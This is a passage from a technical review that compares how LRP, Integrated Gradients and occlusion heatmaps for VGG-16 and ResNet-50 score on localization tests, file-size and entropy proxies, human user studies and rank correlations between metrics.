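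Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, DiFull. It runs each tile through the convolutional layers separately and gives each tile its own classifier, so the other tiles cannot affect that classifier's output. They put images of the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. In a milder version, DiPart, each tile still has its own classifier, but the convolutional filters extend slightly across the borders.

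IG, LRP and occlusion all localized almost perfectly on DiFull. IG passes because the gradient for a disconnected tile is zero, and occlusion passes because covering such a tile changes nothing, although patches that straddle a border assign a little relevance to the disconnected side. Grad-CAM failed because it marked both images of the repeated class. The test can expose a bad method but does not help rank these three, and it does not check whether relevance falls on the right pixels within a tile.

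LRP's pass also depends on how the network is built internally. Rao and colleagues showed that adding two neurons can make the positive-only rule give nearly all the relevance to disconnected tiles. Both neurons collect activity from those tiles, but their effects cancel, so none of the network's outputs change.

Suppose the connected tile contributes 2 to a neuron, and the two new neurons contribute +98 and −98. The total is still 2. The positive-only rule splits the relevance 2 to 98, so the connected tile receives only 2% of it. LRP-0 would send 98 and −98 back to the disconnected tiles, where they would cancel. IG and occlusion would not change either.

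This classifier is unrealistic, but the same weakness matters for ResNet-50, where LRP's results can depend on how the software handles batch normalization.

### Certified localization

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) combines the grid test with a test of which pixels stay important when the image changes slightly.

For each image, they made 100 copies with random noise, computed a heatmap for every copy and marked the top $K$ per cent of pixels. If a pixel was in the top group often enough, they certified it as important. If it was outside often enough, they certified it as unimportant, and otherwise they gave no verdict. The guarantee holds, with 99.9% confidence, for any change to the image smaller than

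$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau$ is the required probability that the pixel stays in its group, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the standard settings of $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is about 0.10. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a 224×224 image would alter each value by less than 0.0003. The guarantee is exact but covers only tiny changes.

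The certified grid score is the share of certified important pixels that lie on the correct tile. Anani and colleagues tested ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and a vision transformer, but not VGG-16 or the standard ResNet-50. They did not run LRP on the transformer.

LRP, RISE and occlusion localized best across the settings. On ResNet-18, all three were almost perfect when only the top 10% of pixels counted as important. LRP and RISE also had many more certified pixels than most other methods, so the paper recommends them. IG had a higher localization score than LRP in some settings, but it had almost no certified pixels, so that score covers only a tiny part of the heatmap.

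This result is evidence that IG's heatmaps are unstable, but less clear evidence that they are unfaithful. The noise used to calculate the certificates is much stronger than the changes the certificates cover, and it may alter how the network reaches its decision, in which case a faithful heatmap should change too. The occlusion and LRP results support those from the ordinary grid test, although LRP again used a positive-only rule in the convolutional layers.

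### Synthetic questions with one relevant object

Arras, Osman and Samek built CLEVR-XAI from computer-generated scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface. Their network answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The same program generates the scenes and the questions, so the exact pixels of the object each question is about are known. The dataset has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones.

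Arras and colleagues measured two things: what share of the relevance falls on the target, and what share of the top-ranked pixels does, with as many pixels counted as the target contains. The averages were:

| Questions and target | LRP, share of relevance | IG, share of relevance | LRP, top pixels | IG, top pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, correct object | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Simple, any object | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
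| Complex, strictest target | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

IG and LRP both assigned little relevance to the background, but IG assigned more than LRP did to the wrong objects. This may not be a mistake, because the network may have to rule out the other objects to find the tiny cyan sphere, and a heatmap could accurately reflect that. The researchers repeated the test with questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. LRP again scored higher, at 0.87 to IG's 0.70, but the network had to find the object first, so the other objects could still have been relevant.

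Some of the misplaced relevance seems to come from the network's uncertainty. When Arras and colleagues kept only the answers in which the network was almost completely confident, LRP's share rose from 0.85 to 0.90 and IG's from 0.71 to 0.75.

Unlike most comparisons, this one tuned both methods, but it used the same simple questions for tuning and scoring. LRP worked best with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule in all hidden layers and a separate rule for the pixels. It did very poorly with LRP-epsilon in every layer. IG worked best with the images' average colour as the baseline. With a black baseline, only 27% of its relevance fell on the correct object.

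That change is larger than the gap between LRP and IG, probably largely because the surface is grey. IG gives no attribution to pixels that match the baseline, so a grey baseline automatically excludes most of a grey background. No single baseline colour could do this for ordinary photographs.

The comparison is indirect evidence about VGG-16 and ResNet-50, because the network it tested has only four convolutional layers and needs a question as well as an image. The study did not include occlusion, and Samek, one of LRP's developers, worked on it.

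### Pasted objects and removable parts

Li and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on about 2.6 million artificial images, each showing one of 53 kinds of object pasted into one of 100 kinds of scene. They trained one version of each network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every kind of object appears in every kind of scene, so the object doesn't help a network name the scene.

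IG's scores reflected this difference. The average score on the object was 0.029 for the scene version of ResNet-50 and 0.076 for the object version. For VGG-16, the averages were 0.031 and 0.079.

Li and colleagues also compared each image with a copy of the same scene without the object. In the scene version, the object should get less relevance than the scenery it hides. IG's heatmaps failed this test for 11% of images on ResNet-50 and 12% on VGG-16. Random heatmaps would fail half the time. The plain gradient failed for less than 1%, although it had done about as badly as IG on insertion. They left out occlusion because it would have taken too long on nearly 380,000 test images, and they did not test LRP.

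Hesse and colleagues designed *FunnyBirds* (2023) to avoid the damage that crude fill-ins cause. It contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the software can redraw it without one of them, leaving no grey hole in the picture. Since every complete bird has all five parts, a bird without a tail cannot be mistaken for another species that never had one.

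The software also records which pixels belong to each part, so an experimenter can compare a part's total relevance with the effect of removing it. This is a cleaner version of a removal test, but it may still favour occlusion, because removing one part at a time amounts to occlusion with patches that fit each part exactly.

### Agreement with removal tests

The box test by Schulz and colleagues is the only one of these tests with scores for all three methods on VGG-16. LRP came first, IG second and occlusion third, as in their removal test, but the order of the two LRP rules was reversed.

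LRP also scores best in grid tests, but there occlusion scores higher than IG. This difference from the box test is more likely due to the scoring than to patch size, which was similar (14 pixels wide in the box test and 16 in the grids). The box test counts only the highest-ranked pixels, whereas the ordinary grid score adds up all positive relevance, including the weak noise that IG spreads over the other tiles. In removal tests, the ranking of IG and occlusion also varies with the settings.

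LRP's lead over IG is more consistent, but these tests do not confirm it fully independently. The LRP versions that did best on the grids and in CLEVR-XAI mostly used positive-only rules, which produce smooth areas of positive relevance. Such areas help when a test measures whether the heatmap picks out the right object or tile, even if the heatmap misrepresents how the network uses it.

Rankings on synthetic images can carry over poorly to photographs. Grad-CAM beat IG in the box test on both ImageNet networks, but in CLEVR-XAI it put only 9% of its relevance on the correct object, compared with 71% for IG. Li and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's ranking changed even between two sets of pasted-object images, and that different training settings could change the ranking of methods on the same architecture. They doubted that such rankings apply to other data. LRP's advantage over IG in CLEVR-XAI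 is therefore weak evidence about VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on photographs, although LRP also beat IG in the box test on VGG-16.

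## Comprehensibility: file sizes and studies with people

A heatmap can pass all of these tests and still be too cluttered to read. Samek and colleagues wrote that the ideal check would measure how much a heatmap improves a person's performance at some task, but they considered such experiments hard to set up. Instead, they compressed each heatmap as a JPEG and recorded the file size. They assumed that heatmaps with less detail, which compress to smaller files, would be easier for people to read.

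### The file sizes

The idea goes back to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, a 2015 paper in which Samek, Binder and colleagues argued that a heatmap should highlight only the relevant parts of an image and so be "as sparse and non-random as possible". They treated low complexity as an auxiliary criterion alongside their removal test. On ImageNet photographs and an older network, LRP heatmaps averaged 13 kilobytes as JPEGs. Heatmaps from deconvolution, which sends signals backwards through the network and discards negative ones, averaged 18 kilobytes, and plain gradient heatmaps averaged 22. The removal test ranked the three methods in the same order.

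The LRP heatmaps were 41% smaller than the gradient heatmaps when saved as JPEGs, but only 13% smaller when saved as PNGs, which preserve every pixel exactly.

In the later comparison of LRP, IG and occlusion, file size was the only measure of comprehensibility. The average sizes in bytes were:

| | Occlusion | LRP | IG | IG divided by LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 698.4 | 1,828.3 | 5,795.0 | 3.2 |
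| ResNet-50 | 693.6 | 2,928.2 | 5,978.0 | 2.0 |
| Change from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | −1% | +60% | +3% | |

Samek and colleagues concluded that occlusion was the most interpretable of the three, although it gives only a rough location. They described IG's heatmaps as "clearly overwhelming", because every pixel contains information.

IG's files were 3.2 times as large as LRP's on VGG-16 but only twice as large on ResNet-50, almost entirely because LRP's files grew. LRP also did worse on ResNet-50 in pixel-flipping, so its heatmaps may have been noisier there. Another possible cause is the downsampling in ResNet-50's skip connections, which can leave a fine grid pattern in LRP heatmaps that takes many bytes to store. The file sizes are not enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether some of the extra detail reflects how the network works.

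### What a small file shows

Occlusion's small files result largely from its settings. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and stores the average of each block, plus any finer detail the block contains. The occlusion heatmaps consist of squares 16 pixels wide. Unless the software smoothed them, every JPEG block falls inside a single square and has no detail to store. Shifting the heatmap sideways by four pixels would put edges inside many blocks and enlarge the file without making the heatmap harder for a person to read. Occlusion's file size also hardly changed between the networks, as expected if it depends mainly on the patch size and stride.

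JPEG files also have a fixed overhead of several hundred bytes for headers and tables, which may account for much of the size of occlusion's files. If the overhead were 300 bytes, LRP's files on VGG-16 would be 3.8 times as large as occlusion's with the overhead excluded, compared with 2.6 times with it included.

A more basic problem is that a blank heatmap would have the smallest file. The 2015 paper contains a less extreme example, a heatmap that evenly marks a whole handwritten "3". It would compress well, but Samek, Binder and colleagues call it useless as an explanation because it does not show what distinguishes a 3 from an 8 or a 9.

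A poorly presented heatmap can also score well on file size. Software often scales a heatmap by its strongest score before colouring it. If one pixel had a hundred times the relevance of any other, the rest of the heatmap would be nearly one colour, making the file smaller but the heatmap unreadable.

The comparison between LRP and IG is more informative because both methods score individual pixels, but it still depends on the settings. Coarser LRP rules would shrink LRP's files, and averaging IG's scores over 16×16 squares would bring its files close to the size of occlusion's.

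### Entropy and sparsity

Samek, Binder and colleagues also measured entropy in 2015, and LRP again had the least complex heatmaps. Entropy depends on how evenly the pixels are spread over the possible shades:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of pixels with shade $v$. A heatmap in a single shade has an entropy of 0, and one that uses 256 shades equally has an entropy of 8 bits. Sparsity measures instead give better scores to heatmaps with relevance concentrated in few pixels.

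These measures can disagree with file size. The table compares four invented heatmaps of 4×4 pixels. The last column counts how many of the 24 pairs of neighbouring pixels differ, as a rough substitute for the detail that JPEG has to store.

| Heatmap | Entropy in bits | Pixels with relevance | Neighbouring pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| One marked 2×2 square | 0.81 | 25% | 4 |
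| Four marked pixels, scattered | 0.81 | 25% | 12 |
| Four 2×2 squares of different strengths | 2 | 100% | 8 |

Entropy and sparsity do not distinguish the compact square from the scattered pixels, because neither depends on where the pixels are. The heatmap with four squares is the most complex by both measures, while the scattered pixels are the most complex by the count of neighbours.

An occlusion heatmap resembles the one with four squares. Its 196 squares could all have different values, which would give an entropy of 7.6 bits. An LRP heatmap with a few sharp outlines on an empty background could have a much lower entropy, despite its larger file. The order of LRP and occlusion could therefore easily reverse if they were ranked by entropy instead of file size. IG would probably come last on all these measures because its relevance is scattered and covers most of the image. Samek and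 colleagues reported only file sizes for these methods.

Szandała (2021), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Saliency Visualizations with Gradual Extrapolation*, used another size-based measure on VGG-16. It counts the pixels that remain after cropping an image to its highlighted areas. The paper's technique for sharpening heatmaps usually lowered this number. The number rose for one picture of a black widow spider, yet Szandała judged the sharpened heatmap more focused on the animal. This example comes from other heatmap methods, but it shows that a size measure can conflict with a person's judgement.

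### Can people predict VGG-16 from LRP heatmaps?

Experiments with people avoid these problems by testing what a person learns. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested LRP with 64 people who had a technical background. They retrained VGG-16 to recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC photographs and used LRP with alpha 2 and beta 1.

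Participants had to predict whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and detected one that wasn't there in the other three. Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps for these examples, but nobody saw a heatmap for the new photograph.

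Participants who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. A rough 95% confidence interval, based on the reported spread of scores, runs from almost no improvement to about 11 percentage points. Showing participants the network's class scores had no significant effect.

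Participants found the network's mistakes especially hard to predict. Across all participants, 79.4% of predictions were right when the network had correctly found the animal, compared with 46.9% when it had made a false detection and 36.7% when it had missed the animal. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Participants expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in 42.9%.

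The paper's conclusion gives somewhat higher figures for the mistakes, 49.2% and 43.8%, which seem to apply only to participants who saw heatmaps. If so, those without heatmaps scored about 45% and 30%, and nearly all the improvement came from photographs on which the network failed. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support conclusions about separate types of outcome, and even the higher figures are below chance, but an improvement on these photographs would be encouraging because people most need help anticipating failures.

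The heatmaps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used, and the researchers separated features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears or legs, from general ones such as background, colour and lighting. Features that a heatmap could highlight made up 83.9% of those named by people who saw heatmaps and 54.6% of those named by people who didn't.

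Knowing that the network responds to a horse's legs is not enough to predict what it will do when the legs are partly hidden. A heatmap also can't mark contrast or lighting directly, because these are properties of the whole image, and the researchers suggest that heatmaps may even lead people to neglect them. They found heatmaps nearly useless when the network missed an animal, because those heatmaps usually contained very little relevance.

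### Integrated gradients and occlusion

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested IG and occlusion, but not LRP, in online experiments with 1,150 people. Each participant saw only one type of heatmap. In each of three sessions, they studied five images with their heatmaps and the network's decisions, then predicted the network's decisions on seven new images without heatmaps.

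There were three tasks, each with two classes:

- **Husky or wolf.** The researchers had trained an Inception network on biased pictures, so that it used the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves.** The network distinguished two plant families that non-experts could not easily tell apart by leaf shape.
- **Foxes.** A standard ResNet-50 had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, two ImageNet classes that it often confused.

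In the animal tasks, the network was wrong on half the images, so people could not succeed simply by naming the right animal.

The usefulness score is the accuracy of people who trained with heatmaps divided by that of people who trained without them, combined over the three sessions. In the last husky session, for example, people who had seen occlusion heatmaps were right 78.1% of the time, against 62.9% for people who had seen none, a ratio of 1.24. An asterisk marks scores significantly better than having no heatmap:

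| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| IG | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient, without sign | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Occlusion did better than IG on the husky task, and the two were nearly equal on the leaves task, though only IG's result there was significant. The tests compared each method with having no heatmap, so they don't establish that either method beat the other. Only about 30 participants per task saw each type of heatmap.

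Colin and colleagues think that the best level of detail depends on what the network uses. In the husky task, the network used large areas of background, which coarse heatmaps show clearly and gradient heatmaps break up into specks. On the leaves, it seemed to use the veins or the edge, which are much finer than an occlusion patch a tenth of the image wide. They gave this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits those for the plain gradient, which tied for last among the real heatmaps on the husky task and for first on the leaves. It also suggests that no single level of detail is best for readers, although a ranking by file size depends on there being one.

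On ResNet-50, no heatmap helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. For example, kit foxes and red foxes both have ears, and a highlighted ear doesn't show whether the network responds to its length, shape or colour. The researchers used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes in each task. The regions were generally most alike for the foxes, with scores from 0.378 to 0.410. But IG's regions on the leaves scored 0.411, and IG helped people there, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

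The fox task also used only one pair of classes, which was chosen to be difficult. Its results are strong evidence that heatmaps can fail to help people understand ResNet-50's mistakes, but weak evidence about easier ImageNet classes.

These results do not include LRP. Gradient times input, the counterpart of LRP-0, did not help significantly in any task, but that is weak evidence about the mixtures of LRP rules used in practice.

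### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

Colin and colleagues also tested the file-size proxy by comparing the JPEG sizes of the six types of real heatmap with their usefulness. On the husky task, the methods with smaller files were clearly more useful. The results for the leaves were inconclusive, and the heatmaps weren't useful on the fox task, so file size could not predict usefulness there. The proxy worked only on the husky task, where the network relied on large, coarse regions, and that correlation is based on only six methods.

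Deletion scores, insertion scores and a third measure of faithfulness also predicted usefulness poorly. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people.

A better removal score is not enough reason to expect a more useful heatmap. The faithfulness scores could still be correct despite these results, because a heatmap can describe the network accurately and be too complicated to learn from, or the network's behaviour can be too irregular for people to predict.

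In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) reached a similar conclusion about localization tests. Their evidence is indirect, because they tested Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation on ResNet-34. Extremal perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that gives a class its highest score. They showed 320 lay people images with the network's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. Some images were adversarial examples.

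| What participants saw besides the confidence score | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmap of the most eye-catching object came from separate software that ignored the classifier. On ImageNet, people's results with it did not differ significantly from their results with the two real explanations. If people can do about as well without information about the network, they may do well with a real heatmap merely because it draws their attention to the object. On the dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation and the similar images, perhaps because these made wrong labels seem more convincing.

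For each image, Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three measures of how well the heatmap matched a box around the object, including the pointing game. The strongest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The other combinations of method and image set had correlations between −0.12 and 0.07. People could often judge a label correctly even when the heatmap barely overlapped the object.

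The title of a workshop paper by Biessmann and Refiano (2021) states a similar result, that quality metrics with and without humans in the loop are not correlated.

However, the task affects what each experiment measures. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a person who recognised the object could answer without understanding the network. In the other two experiments, people had to predict the network's behaviour, which is closer to comprehensibility as Samek and colleagues define it.

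### Liking a heatmap and learning from it

People can also prefer one heatmap to another without learning more from it. Qiu and colleagues showed 39 adults heatmaps from ordinary occlusion and from the researchers' corrected version of it. For each of ten pictures, participants compared the two heatmaps side by side and answered ten questions, such as which was more complete and which they found more reliable.

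They strongly preferred the corrected version. The effect size, which is the average preference divided by how much it varied between people, was 2.01 for trust, 1.91 for the quality of the explanation, 1.70 for understanding and 1.15 for curiosity. Values above 0.8 usually count as large. But the researchers chose pictures on which the two versions visibly differed, so the preference may be weaker on typical images.

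The score for understanding also came from asking people which heatmap helped them understand the system more, not from testing whether they could predict what the network would do. The large preference was not reflected in a separate ImageNet measure of how well the relevance matched the box around the object. On ResNet-50, the two versions scored almost the same (0.812 for ordinary occlusion and 0.811 for the corrected version), and on VGG-16 the corrected version scored slightly worse (0.814, compared with 0.824 for ordinary occlusion).

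Participants who judge which heatmap has "fewer irrelevant details" can rely only on their own idea of what is relevant, so they may accept a heatmap just because it highlights the object they expect. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this as confirmation bias.

Preferences have also influenced which methods researchers test on people. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose LRP after a pilot study in which most participants preferred its outlines to the patches produced by LIME, another explanation method. This preference also conflicts with the file-size proxy, which would tend to favour plain patches. Nguyen and colleagues dropped IG after their own pilot because its heatmaps seemed too noisy to be useful. Yet IG significantly helped people in the leaf task, so researchers who exclude a method for its appearance may miss cases where fine detail helps.

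None of these experiments tested LRP, IG and occlusion together in the same task. The results can't be combined into a ranking, because LRP's gain of 5.6 percentage points came from different people, images and training than the scores for IG and occlusion. Researchers could add LRP to Colin and colleagues' comparison without repeating the whole experiment, since each participant sees only one type of heatmap. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing another method costs about $50 per task.

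## How far different metrics agree

When two studies rank LRP, IG and occlusion differently, the metrics may disagree, or the researchers may have used different settings, images or software. Applying several metrics to the same heatmaps shows whether the metrics themselves disagree, because nothing else changes.

### The same heatmaps under several metrics

In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) ran all three methods on both networks with ImageNet photographs. They do not give the LRP rule or the size of the occlusion patches. Samek and colleagues had earlier compared LRP with occlusion on ResNet-50, also using ordinary photographs.

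One of its tests, average drop, multiplies every pixel by its relevance (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and measures what share of the class probability is lost. The insertion and deletion scores here use the average colour as the fill-in:

| Test | ResNet-50: LRP | IG | Occlusion | VGG-16: LRP | IG | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.425 | 0.230 | 0.207 | 0.343 | 0.159 | 0.196 |
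| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.071 | 0.059 | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| ROAD (lower is better) | 0.199 | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.135 | 0.202 | 0.166 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 66.3% | 96.9% | 94.8% | 85.1% | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 80.3% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 84.8% | 86.9% | 84.5% |

IG came first on deletion and last on ROAD for both networks. One likely reason is that ROAD's interpolation easily fills the gaps left by removing IG's scattered pixels. LRP came last in the pointing game on ResNet-50, where several of its heatmaps had strong noise near the edges of the image. The researchers did not see this noise on VGG-16.

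They also repeated insertion and deletion with three fill-ins (average colour, noise and blur), changing either single pixels or 9×9 regions. With two networks, this makes 12 settings. The table counts how often each method did better:

| Pair | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LRP and IG | LRP 12, IG 0 | LRP 4, IG 8 |
| LRP and occlusion | LRP 12, occlusion 0 | LRP 11, occlusion 1 |
| IG and occlusion | IG 3, occlusion 9 | IG 12, occlusion 0 |

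The 12 experiments reuse the same heatmaps, so they are not independent, but they show where the choice of settings matters. LRP beat IG on deletion only when the test removed whole regions and filled them with the average colour or noise. IG beat occlusion on insertion three times, each time on ResNet-50 and by 0.023 or less.

Some of the disagreement between tests comes from how coarse the heatmaps are. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the IG heatmaps on ResNet-50, IG's average drop improved from 96.9% to 45.0%, better than LRP's. But its deletion score worsened from 0.059 to 0.134, falling behind those of both other methods.

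Average drop also penalizes heatmaps with a few extreme pixels. After scaling, the other pixels have relevances close to zero, so multiplying the image by the heatmap removes most of the image. The researchers therefore kept the most relevant half of the pixels unchanged and blanked the rest. On ResNet-50, IG's average drop fell to 71.0% and occlusion's to 87.5%, which reversed their order. LRP still did best, at 39.8%.

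### Measuring agreement

A rank correlation measures how similarly two metrics order the same methods. Kendall's tau does this by comparing the methods in pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Here $p$ is the number of pairs that both metrics put in the same order and $q$ the number they put in opposite orders. (A fuller version of the formula allows for ties.) Three methods form three pairs, so tau has only four possible values, and the ResNet-50 results above include all of them:

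| Tests compared | Pairs in the same order | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| ROAD and average drop | 3 | 1 |
| Insertion and deletion | 2 | 0.33 |
| Deletion and ROAD | 1 | −0.33 |
| Insertion and pointing game | 0 | −1 |

Two random rankings of three methods have a one in six chance of being identical, so perfect agreement is weak evidence that two metrics measure the same thing.

Vandersmissen and Oramas calculated their correlations differently. They took one method at a time and checked whether it scored well on the same images under different metrics. After they adjusted the scales so that higher was better on both, insertion and deletion had correlations between −0.64 and −0.72 on ResNet-50. They concluded that the two metrics use opposite criteria for a good heatmap.

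A simpler explanation is that both scores depend on the network's confidence as well as the quality of the heatmap. Suppose two heatmaps are equally good, but the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one image and 0.3 on the other. If every point on the curves shrinks in proportion, the first image might have an insertion score of 0.6 and a deletion score of 0.12, and the second 0.2 and 0.04. The first heatmap would then look better on insertion and worse on deletion. The same effect could inflate the correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between different settings of the same metric.

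In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each metric over 2,000 ImageNet images before comparing rankings. They applied 14 metrics to nine methods, including IG but not LRP or occlusion, and to three dummy heatmaps that explain nothing. They considered two metrics potentially redundant if tau exceeded 0.9, which means the metrics put at most three of the 66 pairs among these 12 sets of heatmaps in opposite orders.

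| Metrics compared | What they measure | Tau, ResNet-50 | Tau, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and complexity | How concentrated the relevance is | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Maximum and average sensitivity | Stability under small changes to the image | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate | Whether relevance matches the effect of removal | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Randomized weights and random class | Whether the heatmap changes with the network or class | 0.76 | 0.76 |

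Metrics from different groups showed no significant correlation, which is not a problem because a concentrated heatmap can still be unstable or unfaithful. No two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on every network and dataset the researchers tried, which is more worrying because these metrics are all supposed to measure the same property.

The choice of fill-in explains part of the disagreement. On ResNet-50, pixel-flipping with two different fill-ins sometimes produced two rankings with a tau below 0.2 between them, meaning that at least 40% of the pairs changed order. A version that removed 14×14 patches instead of pixels always gave a tau above 0.85.

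### Average ranks

Researchers often deal with disagreement by ranking the methods on every metric and averaging the ranks. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, did this for 11 methods, including IG and occlusion but not LRP. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and scored only those that the network classified correctly. The ResNet-50 results for IG and occlusion were:

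| Metric | IG | Occlusion | IG's rank | Occlusion's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.320 | 0.248 | 6 | 9 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.055 | 0.073 | 3 | 7 |
| Information curve, confidence (higher is better) | 0.422 | 0.624 | 7 | 2 |
| Information curve, accuracy (higher is better) | 0.422 | 0.624 | 7 | 2 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.090 | 6 | 11 |
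| Sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.350 | 0.000 | 5 | 1 |
| Average rank | | | 5.67 | 5.33 |

The information-curve scores come from restoring regions of a blurred image and plotting the result against the amount of information in the image, rather than the number of pixels restored. Infidelity compares the change in output predicted from the heatmap with the actual change when noise alters the image. Sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap under a small change to the image.

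Occlusion's slightly better average depends on counting one result twice. The two information-curve scores have identical published values for every method, although one is based on the network's confidence and the other on whether its answer is correct. With one left out, IG has the better average, 5.4 against 6.0 for occlusion. The main paper also lists different average ranks for the same network and images, 5.50 for IG and 4.00 for occlusion.

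Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. IG and occlusion rank five places apart on infidelity, where their scores differ by 0.007, and also on the information curve, where they differ by 0.202. The standard deviation of infidelity scores across images was almost 0.2, so the 0.007 gap means little. The researchers also rescaled all heatmaps to between 0 and 1 before scoring them, which removes the original magnitudes that infidelity depends on.

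Occlusion's sensitivity of exactly 0.000 may be an artefact. Kowsar and colleagues attribute it to the method's deterministic sliding window, but the plain gradient is also deterministic and scored 0.477. A small change to the image should alter the network's outputs, and therefore the occlusion scores, at least slightly. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* reports occlusion sensitivities of 0.898 and 0.742 for ResNet-50 on two sets of medical scans. Without this metric and the duplicate, the averages become 5.5 for IG and 7.25 for occlusion.

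Guided backpropagation had the best average rank, 3.83, in the supplement's ImageNet results for ResNet-50. It had done badly when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. None of the six metrics tests for that failure, so the failure could not affect the average rank.

Integrated Gradients' (IG's) lead on insertion is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of each average is only about 0.003 to 0.004. But the scores varied greatly between images, with standard deviations of 0.23 for IG and 0.17 for occlusion. If the two scores varied independently and followed normal distributions, IG would do better than occlusion on about 60% of images.

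### Repeated metrics in an average

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, tested all three methods on ResNet-50 with ten faithfulness metrics. They were promoting their own method, which learns to produce heatmaps that score well on such metrics and ranked first overall. They had less reason to favour any of the three methods compared here. Their ImageNet results included:

| Metric | LRP | IG | Occlusion |
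|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.078 | 0.285 |
| Region perturbation (higher is better) | 0.648 | 0.666 | 0.457 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.450 | 0.368 | 0.507 |
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.345 | 0.244 | 0.053 |
| Average rank among 15 methods, all ten metrics | 4.5 | 5.4 | 10.9 |

Region perturbation and deletion are two forms of the same measurement. Region perturbation measures the average fall in probability as the most relevant regions are removed, and deletion measures the average probability that remains. The two scores should therefore add up to the probability for the intact image, and for all three methods they add up to about 0.74.

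Four of the ten metrics, including these two, remove the most relevant regions first. On all four, IG ranked first or second and occlusion ranked last. Only two, insertion and "negative perturbation", depend on the opposite order of removal. On both, occlusion ranked 5th and LRP 6th, while IG ranked 11th and 15th. If each order had equal weight, the average ranks over these six metrics would be 5.3 for LRP, 7.1 for IG and 10.0 for occlusion. LRP would still lead, but IG's advantage over occlusion would shrink from 5.5 places to 2.9.

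Guo and colleagues also prove that a heatmap whose scores best match the effect of every possible set of removals would be best on all ten metrics. Most networks have no such heatmap. Even for the invented dog detector, the best deletion score and the best insertion score required different rankings, so perfectly designed metrics can still disagree.

The *DeepFaith* results also help explain why Kowsar and colleagues found that IG beat occlusion on insertion, while *Poly-CAM* found the opposite on ResNet-50. Occlusion lost to IG with 10×10 patches, but won with the 50×50 patches in *DeepFaith* and the 64×64 patches in *Poly-CAM*. Small patches also lowered occlusion's scores in the tests by Schulz and colleagues.

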